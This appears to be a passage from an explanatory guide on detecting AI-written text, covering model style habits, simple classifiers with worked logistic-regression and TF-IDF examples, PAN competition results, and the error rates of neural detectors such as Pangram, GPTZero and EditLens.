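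Models from the same company were usually no more alike than models from competing companies. The Claude models, for example, were scattered among GPT and Gemini models. The instructions a model received could matter more than its origin. When GPT-3.5 Turbo ran with the long set of instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with a short prompt. Changing how randomly the models chose tokens made no systematic difference.

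In HAP-E, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini joined clauses with "and" less often than people did, while all the Llama models did so more often. Both GPT models used more downtoners than people, and the Llama models used fewer. A classifier trained on the 66 features mostly confused models with others from the same family, such as GPT-4o with GPT-4o Mini.

The two results are compatible. HAP-E compares closely related models from two companies, whereas Milička and colleagues included several generations from each company, and a new generation can have new habits. Averaging many features into six dimensions can also hide a difference in a single feature. Informational, explicit prose is therefore the better sign that a model wrote the text, while habits such as "less X, more Y" are more useful for identifying which model, at least until its next version. Word choice also helps identify the model. Rudnicka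 found that ChatGPT tended to write "glucose" in texts about diabetes, where Gemini wrote "blood sugar".

### What experienced readers notice

People who read a lot of chatbot prose can learn to recognise these habits without counting anything. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI and explain each decision. Five of the readers often used chatbots for writing but had no special training, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article. Some of the AI articles came from models told to avoid the obvious signs of AI writing.

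The readers relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, but they also mentioned formality, originality and clarity in their explanations. Removing the typical vocabulary leaves those other qualities mostly unchanged, which may be why the instructions did not fool the readers.

Most people are much worse at this. AI Sidequest reports that they do no better than chance, apart from a small number who use language models daily. People may also treat good writing as a sign of AI. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user named Campbell who defended herself against accusations of using AI about a dozen times in five months. She complained that people accused her whenever she typed "something intelligent".

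The five readers made only one error in 300, but their true error rate could still be nearly 2%, and a vote hides the mistakes of individual readers. The models were GPT-4o, o1-pro and versions of Claude from the same period, whose habits differ from those of current models. Someone who stopped using chatbots in 2025 would probably still be looking for older signs, such as em dashes.

Readers agree much less about whether a text is bad. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI text. They asked 19 specialists, including writers, linguists and philosophers, what the word meant to them, and turned the answers into seven kinds of fault, such as irrelevance, low information density and an unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then decided whether each of 250 texts was slop and highlighted its faults.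 The texts were 150 of the news articles that Russell and colleagues had released and 100 short answers to search queries.

The editors hardly agreed in their overall verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between −0.12 and 0.11 for each pair. They agreed more about where the problems were, and between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to count as slop, and irrelevance was the strongest single predictor.

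Shaib and colleagues then tried to predict automatically which texts the editors would label as slop. Features of sentence structure alone worked better than vocabulary or all the features together, but the best AUROC was only 0.68 ± 0.09. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did worse. Given the same guide as the editors, they labeled 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and their labels agreed with the editors' no better than chance.

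## How a simple classifier turns habits into a verdict

Once a program has counted a text's marker words, dashes and sentence patterns, a detector still has to combine the counts into a verdict. Logistic regression is one of the simplest methods for this, and it works in five steps:

1. Count each feature, usually per 1,000 words so that the length of the text matters less.
2. Standardise each count by subtracting the average for the training texts and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 2 then means "two standard deviations above average", whether the feature is common or rare.
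3. Multiply each standardised value by a weight, then add up the results and a constant. The total is the score.
4. Turn the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a large positive score comes close to 1 and a large negative one comes close to 0.
5. Compare the probability with a threshold.

During training, developers supply texts labelled as human or AI, and the program adjusts the weights and the constant to make the correct labels as probable as possible. It usually also penalises large weights, so that a few odd texts cannot give one feature too much influence.

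### A worked example

An invented detector uses three features, with the formula

score = −1 + 1.2a + 0.9b + 0.5c

where a stands for marker words, b for sentence uniformity and c for dashes, all standardised. The table shows its calculation for one text.

| Feature | This text | Average | Standard deviation | Standardised value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker words per 1,000 words | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.80 |
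| Sentence uniformity (0 to 10) | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Dashes per 1,000 words | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

The contributions add up to 3.25, and the constant reduces the score to 2.25. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.90.

If the writer deletes every dash, the text has fewer dashes than average, so c drops from 2 to −1, the score to 0.75 and the probability to 0.68. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 still labels the text as AI, but one with a threshold of 0.8 no longer does, although the marker words and the even sentences are still there.

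A detector with more features depends less on each one. Suppose thirteen features each contribute 0.25 and the constant is still −1. The probability is again 0.90, but if the writer brings one feature back to the average, the probability falls only to 0.88. The writer would have to bring nine of the thirteen back to the average to lower it to 0.5.

The score is the logarithm of the odds that the text is AI-generated, so one more standard deviation of marker words multiplies those odds by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Mosteller and Wallace also added logarithms of odds, but logistic regression fits all the weights together. If "delve" and "underscore" tend to occur in the same texts, the fit can split the weight between them instead of counting the same evidence twice.

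### Fourteen features and eight models

Shan and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 14 features, including punctuation, sentence length, the share of long words and two readability formulas. They had started with 26 and dropped those that duplicated others or added little. Their collection contained about 5,000 texts by people and 40,000 by eight downloadable models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families. The texts came from five domains: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories.

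The table shows the accuracy on new texts of the same kinds, half of them human, so that guessing would give 50%.

| Texts in training and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All models and domains | 91.7% |
| One domain at a time | 92.6% to 95.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B only | 79.5% |
| Qwen 72B only | 92.5% |
| Each of the other six models | 95.4% to 99.1% |

Two features were useful almost everywhere. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use of words, with the formula

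entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the text that each different word makes up. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its lexical diversity is 0.8. "The" makes up two fifths of the sentence and each other word one fifth, which gives an entropy of 1.92. In "The cat saw a dog", no word occurs twice, and the two values rise to 1 and 2.32.

On average, the AI texts were two standard deviations above the human ones in lexical diversity and one standard deviation above them in entropy. A model can avoid repetition within each text and still use the same words in all of them, so this result is consistent with the finding in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* that people use a wider range of words.

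Differences in length alone cannot explain why the AI texts had both higher lexical diversity and higher entropy. A shorter text tends to have higher lexical diversity because it repeats fewer words, but lower entropy because it has room for fewer different words. The two features also remained among the most important when Shan and colleagues controlled for length.

To measure how much a feature mattered, they shuffled its values among the training texts, retrained the classifier and recorded how far the accuracy fell. They ran this test on the whole collection and separately on each domain and model, 14 times in all. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 of the tests, and entropy in 12. The other features were less consistent. The share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, mattered most for Reddit answers and WikiHow guides but hardly at all for stories.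 For GPT-OSS 120B, the best feature was burstiness, which measures how unequal the frequencies of a text's words are.

Two commercial models also seemed harder to detect, with an accuracy of 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. But these tests used fewer texts, so the figures may not be comparable with the others. Another small test varied how randomly Llama 8B picked its tokens, and accuracy was only 79.5% to 82.2%, compared with 97.8% for the same model in the main experiment. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop for the commercial models comes from their style.

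### AI-edited text has a different footprint

For AI-edited text, Shan and colleagues had three of the models revise 1,000 of the human texts. They used 31 prompts, which asked for changes such as better grammar, a different tone or a shorter text, with three target amounts of editing. This produced 273,420 usable texts.

Editing raised lexical diversity slightly but lowered entropy. If it were a weaker form of generation, it should have raised both a little. Shortening a text would produce the same combination, so changes in length may be part of the reason. GPT-OSS 120B, the only editor that kept the length about the same, raised entropy.

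The most consistent effect was a fall in lexical density, the share of content words. Its effect size was −3.10, which the researchers calculated by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. A value this large means that nearly all texts changed in the same direction, not that they moved outside the normal human range. The fall is surprising because *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found more adjectives and fewer pronouns after minimal edits by models, which should raise the share of content words. The two experiments used different texts and prompts, and it would be unwise to treat low lexical density as a general sign of AI editing.

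A detector normally has only the edited version, so it cannot measure the change from the original. This helps explain why the AUROC for edited versus human text, mentioned earlier, was only 0.80, compared with 0.98 for edited versus generated text. When Shan and colleagues trained a classifier on all three labels, it misclassified edited texts as human far more often than as generated. EditLens, a neural detector trained to estimate the amount of AI editing, had the opposite strengths. Its better version scored 0.97 on human versus edited text but 0.85 on edited versus generated text. Averaging its scores with those of the logistic regression gave 0.94 on the first task and 0.99 on the second.

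Finer distinctions are harder still. In 2025, one task at PAN, a yearly series of research competitions on identifying authors, was to sort texts into six kinds, such as human text that a model had polished and AI text that a person had edited. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 21 systems reached an F1 score of 0.65.

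### Words as features

Instead of choosing a few features in advance, developers can let a classifier use thousands of words. A common way to turn the words into numbers is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, the value of a word in a text is

number of times the text contains the word × ln(N ÷ n)

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. If "underscores" occurs in 20 of 1,000 training texts, the second factor is ln 50, or 3.9, and a text that uses the word twice gets a value of 7.8. A word that occurs in every text gets zero, because ln 1 is 0. That would discard "the" and "of", although such words can be good evidence of authorship, so common software uses a variant that keeps them with a low value. The same formula works for pairs of words and longer sequences. A classifier such as logistic regression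 then learns a weight for each word or sequence.

Sun and colleagues applied this method to answers from the five chat models in their experiment. Logistic regression on TF-IDF values for words and word pairs identified the right model 85.5% of the time. Most of the phrases with the largest weights connect or introduce sentences, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude.

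To find out which properties of the text a neural classifier needed, the researchers also altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
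| Only the formatting, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o mini | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations by GPT-4o mini | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries by GPT-4o mini | 58.1% |

Accuracy stayed high after shuffling, which destroys the sentences but keeps the choice of words. It also stayed high after translation, which replaces all the words but keeps most of the content, so the models must differ in what they include in an answer as well as in how they word it. Accuracy fell much further with summaries, which leave out many details of the content.

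For the paraphrase result, Sun and colleagues' classifier had learned from 10,000 paraphrased answers by each model, all rewritten by the same program. A detector trained only on original AI text would not have that advantage, so it might not work on text that somebody has paraphrased to avoid detection.

### Forty words and some punctuation

In another 2025 PAN task, competitors had to decide whether a person or a model had written each text. Larson (2025), in *Generative AI Detection Using Simple Feature Selection and SVM*, used only 55 features. Forty were the most useful words and word pairs, nearly all ordinary ones such as "the", "of", "not", "she" and "in the". The other 15 were punctuation patterns, such as a comma or a question mark followed by a closing quotation mark. Larson's classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between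 two classes, and it took less than a minute to train.

Larson's system scored 0.850 with punctuation alone, 0.924 with words alone and 0.949 with both on the validation texts, which came from the same sources as the training texts. Each score is an average of five measures, including AUROC and F1, and a perfect score is 1. On the final test, the system's score fell to 0.885, placing it 20th out of 24.

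Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *StylOch at PAN*. They counted several thousand features, including word sequences and grammatical labels, in more than 560,000 training texts. Their classifier used boosted trees, which are long series of small decision trees, each correcting some errors of the trees before it. The table compares both entries with the competition's winner and the organisers' simple baseline program. It shows the organisers' final figures, which correct an error in the scores they first released.

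| System | Score | False positive rate | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner: a fine-tuned language model | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Baseline: 1,000 TF-IDF features | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Boosted trees with several thousand features | 0.897 | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| 40 words and word pairs, 15 punctuation patterns | 0.885 | 23.4% | 11.6% |

The baseline finished ahead of 16 of the 24 entries, so counting words is a respectable method. The results also suggest that more training data helps only if it resembles the test data. Most of the texts that Ochab and colleagues added came from models such as GPT-3.5 and BLOOM, which were already old by 2025.

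A false positive rate of 23.4% would make Larson's system useless for judging students, although its overall score looks close to the others'. It would wrongly flag about seven students in a class of 30 who had all written their own essays.

The competition also showed a limit to combining many weak signals. The organisers had models disguise their style in various ways. Beginning every sentence with an alliteration made no significant difference to detection, but most systems usually failed to detect text from models told to write like a seven-year-old. That instruction changes vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation together, so few of the usual signals remain.

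### A published list of AI words

Teachers can check a list of words more easily than the weights of a classifier. In October 2024, the company GPTZero began publishing lists of words and phrases that are more common in AI text than in human text, with a ratio for each. *Can GPTZero's AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?* (Schmalz and Tack, 2025) tested whether the lists could distinguish 1,000 university essays by students from 2,000 essays on the same assignments by older versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

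The classifier was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if words occurred independently. Using all 245 terms that GPTZero had published by March 2025, its best accuracy at telling ChatGPT's essays from students' essays was 75.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 59% of ChatGPT's essays and wrongly flagged about 8% of the students'. For Claude's essays, its accuracy was only 52.2%. When the classifier could use every word in the essays, accuracy rose to 92.9% for ChatGPT and 96.4% for Claude.

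One reason for the poor result is that GPTZero ranks terms by ratio. This favours rare terms, as it did in the research on excess vocabulary. By GPTZero's count, "provide valuable insights" is 332 times as common in AI text as in human text, yet it occurred only 17 times in ChatGPT's 1,000 essays. "Fostering" has a ratio of 9 but occurred 236 times. Of the 245 terms, 147 did not occur in any essay, human or AI. Many of these, such as "objective study aimed", seem to come from scientific papers.

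The comparison favours the classifier that used every word, because it was trained on other essays by the same models for the same kind of assignment. GPTZero compiled its lists from 3.3 million other texts. A teacher who trained a classifier on one set of essays and used it on the next year's class would probably score below 96%.

### Why high scores can mislead

A classifier learns any difference between the human and AI texts in its training data, even one unrelated to who wrote them. Suppose all the human essays are about football and all the AI essays are about climate change. "Goalkeeper" would then be an excellent sign of human authorship, and the classifier would do well on any test with the same flaw. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting human and AI texts on the same prompts. They should also put all texts on a given prompt in either the training set or the test set,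 because otherwise the classifier may benefit from having seen the prompt in training.

Genre can have the same effect. In the training data for PAN 2025, passages from novels made up 80% of the human texts but only 51% of the AI texts. Four out of five texts that were not from novels were AI-generated. Larson's features include "he", "her" and "said", which are common in stories, so the classifier could have gained some accuracy just by recognising fiction. The human novels were also from the nineteenth century. The organisers asked the models to imitate them, but the classifiers may still have partly learned to tell nineteenth-century English from modern English.

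A classifier can also use formatting and opening words as shortcuts. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a classifier could identify which chat model wrote an answer 73.1% of the time from headings, lists and bold type alone, and about half the time from the first word alone. A detector that relied on these signs would lose them if somebody copied the text into an essay without the formatting or the opening "Certainly!".

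In the collection used by *StoryScope* (2026), the median length was 4,973 words for stories by people and 3,355 for stories by models, so a detector could have done fairly well by counting words. *StoryScope* therefore repeated its test on 2,754 stories of matching length. The macro-F1 of its main classifier, which uses features of the plot and characters, stayed at 93.2%.

Length also affects the threshold. Many detectors average a score over all the tokens in a text, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. In the simplest case, its standard deviation doubles when the text is a quarter as long. A threshold that flags only 1% of long human texts is 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. For human texts a quarter as long, the same threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations above the average and flags 12.2% of them. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives this example but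 also found that real scores can behave differently, because the human average may change with length. In one of its tests, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts flagged only 1% of very short ones. A single accuracy figure for texts of mixed length doesn't show either error.

Short texts also contain less evidence. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut student essays from about 300 words to as few as 50, and every detector it tested became less accurate. None of the three detectors in *How Short Is Too Short?* could catch 80% of AI texts at any length up to 200 tokens.

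A detector's performance drops most on kinds of text that were not in its training data. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a competition to recognise AI-written solutions to problems. All the training examples were about mathematics, but 84% of the test examples were about other subjects, mainly business. Condrey's first classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.97 on held-out mathematics and 0.69 on the test. One of its strongest signs of AI was the heading "Final Answer", which the model DeepSeek-R1 put in its mathematical solutions but which never appeared in the test.

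Condrey then removed such features and added vocabulary measures that apply to any text, but this raised the test score by only 0.009. Asking two Claude models whether each solution was AI-written, and using the classifier only when the models disagreed, worked much better and scored 0.85. Ochab and colleagues had a similar problem before PAN 2025. Their classifier, trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, had an F1 score of 0.54 on reviews and news.

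New models can cause the same problem. A classifier that learned from GPT-4.1 to associate em dashes with AI would wrongly count them as evidence of AI when distinguishing human writing from that of GPT-5.4, which uses fewer em dashes than people do. But an unfamiliar model is not always hard to detect. The organisers of PAN 2025 left OpenAI's o1 out of the training data, and its texts were not especially hard to detect, although the organisers had found them difficult in earlier work.

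Models may also resemble each other enough for a detector to recognise text from a model it wasn't trained on. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without any of Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Such a resemblance can arise when one model is trained on another's output. After the researchers fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier could tell their outputs apart only 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

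*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concludes that detectors learn the traits of the AI texts in their training data, not of AI writing in general. It found that linear models, such as logistic regression, which add up weighted features, have lower peak accuracy than more complex models but lose less of it on new kinds of text. Its detectors also wrongly flagged technical writing, whose limited vocabulary can resemble that of AI-generated text.

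The best remedy seems to be more varied training data. Condrey's entry for the general AI detection task at PAN 2026 combined a neural detector with simpler classifiers. It scored 0.979 on the previous year's test but 0.891 on the new one. The second-place system scored 0.974 on the new test. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) attributes the system's performance on unfamiliar text to a careful choice of training examples.

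## Neural detectors and how often they err

A neural detector learns its features from its training examples, without anyone having to choose them in advance. Like a simple classifier, it can also learn misleading differences, so choosing good examples is just as important.

### Training Pangram on its mistakes

The detector Pangram comes from a company of the same name. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, explain that they started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, when little AI text was in circulation. They pair each human training text with a "synthetic mirror", an AI text of similar topic and length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gives the name of the business, the number of stars and the length. For an essay, a model suggests a title and then writes a new essay to fit it. Some prompts also supply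 the opening sentences, which pushes the model towards the human writer's style. The developers also delete giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay" from the AI texts.

Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of text, and it stayed below 98% even with 100,000. Most pairs are so easy to tell apart that the network learns nothing more from them. Emi and Spero therefore search for difficult texts, a procedure called hard negative mining:

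1. Train the network on an initial set of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the remaining human texts and collect those it wrongly labels as AI.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these, add both versions to the training set and train again.
4. Repeat until the detector stops improving.

Suppose the network mistakes a stiffly worded encyclopedia entry for AI text. In the next round, it trains on that entry, labelled as human, and an equally stiff AI version, labelled as AI. Stiffness no longer separates the two, so the network has to learn a subtler difference.

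According to the company's own figures, this procedure reduced the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on human texts kept out of training, and from 5.34% to 0.05% for Wikipedia articles. These texts came from the same sources as the training texts, so the figures are weak evidence of how the detector performs on unfamiliar kinds of writing. Emi and Spero also tested the detector on email, which they had left out of training, but report a false positive rate of 0.8% in one place and zero in another.

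### Scoring how much a model changed

The labels "human" and "AI" are not enough for a text that a person and a model wrote together. If a person writes half a review and a chatbot finishes it, each sentence still has one author. If the chatbot instead expands a person's rough draft, every sentence mixes the person's ideas with the model's wording. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) presents a network for the second case, which estimates the amount of AI editing on a scale from 0 to 1. Pangram has used this network as its basis since version 3.0.

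Pangram describes the training. Three commercial models edited human-written news, reviews, web articles and stories, using 303 prompts such as "Make this more descriptive". The developers then measured how far each edited text had moved from its original. A program can do this by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculating the cosine distance between the lists:

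cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24 ÷ 25, or 0.04. Real lists are much longer. Unedited human texts have a score of 0, and the developers gave fully AI-generated texts a score of 1. Three people with long experience of AI text judged which text in each pair of edited texts a model had edited more. Their judgements generally agreed with the distances.

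The network itself never sees the original, because a teacher has only the essay that a student hands in. It learns to predict the distance from the edited version alone. The company gives an example in which ChatGPT edited a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro:

| Request to ChatGPT | Score | Pangram's label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean it up for a literary journal | 0.52 | Lightly edited |
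| Make the language more vibrant | 0.79 | Moderately edited |
| Rewrite it in Ishiguro's style | 0.89 | Fully AI |

A score of 0.52 does not mean that a model wrote 52% of the words, or that there is a 52% chance of AI use. The label also depends on where the developers set the cutoffs. The downloadable version of EditLens that Shan and colleagues tested labels any text scoring above 0.63 as AI-generated, so a text scoring 0.79 would count as fully AI.

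A single score also cannot show whether a model rewrote a few sentences heavily or made light changes throughout. *MixDetect* (2026) therefore scores each word and reports the scope of the editing, its intensity and the product of the two. The product is 0.18 both when a model rewrites a fifth of a text with an intensity of 0.9 and when it edits nine tenths with an intensity of 0.2. These products rank texts in nearly the same order as EditLens scores do, with a correlation of at least 0.91.

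### GPTZero's labels

Early versions of GPTZero measured how predictable a text was to a language model. The current detector is a neural network that learns from labelled examples, as its developers explain in *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026). It labels a text as human, AI or mixed, and also estimates for each sentence whether a model wrote it. During training, the network minimises

L = L_d + αL_s

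where L_d measures its errors on whole documents, L_s measures its errors on sentences, and α sets how much the sentences count.

The mixed label removes an ambiguity, because with only two labels, "50% AI" could mean either that a model certainly wrote half the text or that there is an even chance it wrote all of it. GPTZero's "AI" label covers text that a model wrote, text that a model wrote and then reworded, and text that a person wrote and a model polished. A student who wrote an essay and asked a chatbot to improve the grammar could therefore have it labeled "AI", and the label would be correct by GPTZero's definition. In the company's own test of 4,631 polished texts, the detector put 90% in the polished category and mistook 4% for human text.

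Pangram and GPTZero have each published tests in which their own detector did best. Emi and Spero of Pangram reported in 2024 that GPTZero missed 10% of AI texts, while Pangram was 99% accurate. Adam and colleagues at GPTZero reported in 2026 that Pangram missed 12.8% of AI-written scientific abstracts and 11.2% of product reviews, compared with 0.8% and 1.7% for GPTZero. They acknowledge that companies can pick favourable tests because the field has no standard one.

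### Accuracy without a reason to check

A neural network can use the exact wording of a text, which a short list of features leaves out. Shan and colleagues found that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times. None of the 14 features they counted records either word, but EditLens can use both words and the sentences around them. This helps explain why EditLens separated edited from human text much better than their logistic regression did.

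The disadvantage of neural detectors is that nobody can check how they reach a verdict. With logistic regression, a writer can see how much the dashes added to the score and work out the verdict without them. Pangram says in *How does Pangram work?* that habits such as em dashes are only one signal among hundreds of thousands. This should protect people who like dashes, but no one could go through hundreds of thousands of signals to contest a result.

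GPTZero offers a partial substitute called Deep Scan, which highlights the sentences that most affected the label. When Adam and colleagues removed the highlighted sentences in a test on 100 documents, the estimated probability of AI fell, so the sentences did affect the result. But the highlighting does not show what made them suspicious. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) also warns that Pangram's label for a passage may depend on its context, though this is based on informal trials, not a systematic test.

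### An independent comparison

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. They also had four models write a counterpart to each passage, with similar content and length. The table covers the human passages.

| Kind of text | Passages | Average length in words |
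|---|---|---|
| Novels | 1,000 | 967 |
| News | 300 | 460 |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detectors made these errors:

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Missed: GPT-4.1 | Missed: Claude Opus 4 | Missed: Claude Sonnet 4 | Missed: Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
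| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |

Originality.ai's high miss rates are partly due to the threshold. When Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and kind of text, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of any model's texts of any kind. Its best threshold for novels was 0.003, so even a score near zero could indicate AI text. The error rates at these thresholds are somewhat too low for all the detectors, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors. A free detector from the time of GPT-2, an early language model, flagged 95% of the human texts at the 0.5 threshold, so results for old detectors can't be used to judge current ones.

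Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution decide the highest false positive rate it can accept and then choose the threshold that satisfies it. With the strictest limit they tried, 1 in 10,000, Pangram still missed only about 1% of most models' texts. But 1,992 human passages are too few to confirm such a low rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.15% of human texts would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on 1,992 of them. Half of the passages came from novels in Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, and old novels may be unusually easy to distinguish from a modern model's prose.

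### Essays and web pages from before ChatGPT

Essays written for a real purpose are a more realistic test. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so almost every flag on an essay from 2020 to 2022 should be a false positive. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly flag rates for those three years.

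| Result that counts as AI | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

Pangram's "mixed" label is much less reliable than its "AI" label. In the worst year, an admissions office that treated "mixed" as proof of cheating would have wrongly accused almost one applicant in eight. Error rates are higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submits several essays, any of which could be falsely flagged. With an error rate of 0.3% per essay, the chance of at least one error in five essays is 1 − 0.997⁵, or about 1.5%.

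Isley and colleagues could not measure how many AI essays the detectors missed, because nobody knows which recent applicants used a model. In 2025, GPTZero labeled at least one essay from 56% of applicants as "AI" with high confidence, and Pangram labeled at least one from 46% as "AI". Some of this difference could come from polished essays, which GPTZero counts as AI.

The two detectors also disagree about newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human, but only 10 of the second as AI. Nobody knows who or what wrote the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right, but it shows that two detectors with few known false positives can still give very different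 estimates of AI use.

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's own error rates for Pangram 4, with 0.0041% of human texts wrongly flagged as AI and 0.34% of AI texts missed. The false positive rate is the source of the claim of one mistake per 24,000 documents in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. That claim covers only human texts, and the detector misses about one AI text in 300. The company also reports an AUROC of 0.9916. A detector with those two error rates would have an AUROC of at least 0.9965 on the same texts, so the company probably measured the AUROC on a harder set.

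Independent checks support the company's very low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when there should have been almost no AI text. Pangram flagged two pages, or 0.01%. The expected number at the company's rate is about 0.8, and two or more flags would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that version 4.1 produced no false positives and detected 96.7% of fully AI-written documents.

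### Writers whose first language is not English

In 2023, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* tested detectors of the time on 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students. According to Emi and Spero, it found a consistent bias against these writers, perhaps because their language was simpler. Detectors that look for predictable text are especially prone to this bias, because a learner with a small vocabulary tends to choose common words.

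Later results are much better. Emi and Spero report that an October 2023 version of GPTZero flagged 7 of the 91 essays, or 1 if "possible AI content" did not count as a flag. Pangram flagged none of them. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and about five of 5,600 essays (0.09%) by undergraduates in Asia. Pangram's training pool included 165,000 texts by non-native writers, but not the 91 essays.

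These are company figures, but Isley and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion. Among essays written before ChatGPT, they found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. People who apply to a competitive American master's programme probably write better English than most learners, so this result may not extend to beginners.

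Translated text remains a problem for detectors. Pangram (2026) acknowledged that version 3.3 had a slightly higher false positive rate than the previous version on human text translated by Google Translate. A reviewer for an AI conference reported writing five reviews in Chinese and having GPT translate them. Pangram labelled one as lightly edited, two as moderately edited and two as heavily edited. Those labels are defensible because a model chose the English words, but they do not show that the model contributed any of the opinions.

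Detectors also miss AI text more easily in languages other than English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 detected 71% of non-English AI texts, and an open detector found only 36% of them.

### Short texts, stray text and mixed authorship

Commercial detectors also do worse on very short texts. Jabarian and Imas tested them on 160 human-written passages of under 50 words. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews among them, while GPTZero flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. Originality.ai did not score some of the passages because they were too short, which may be the best way to handle them.

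Long documents cause a different problem because detectors divide them into segments. According to Pangram, the version of its detector before 3.3 sometimes labelled AI documents of over 2,000 words as mixed because it misclassified segments near the end as human.

Text that isn't part of the essay can also change the result. Isley and colleagues removed headings, essay questions and formatting marks left over from file conversion, and checked that the essays themselves stayed the same. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to not AI. Pasting a whole file into a detector, including the assignment's instructions, could therefore flag an essay that would not be flagged on the student's words alone.

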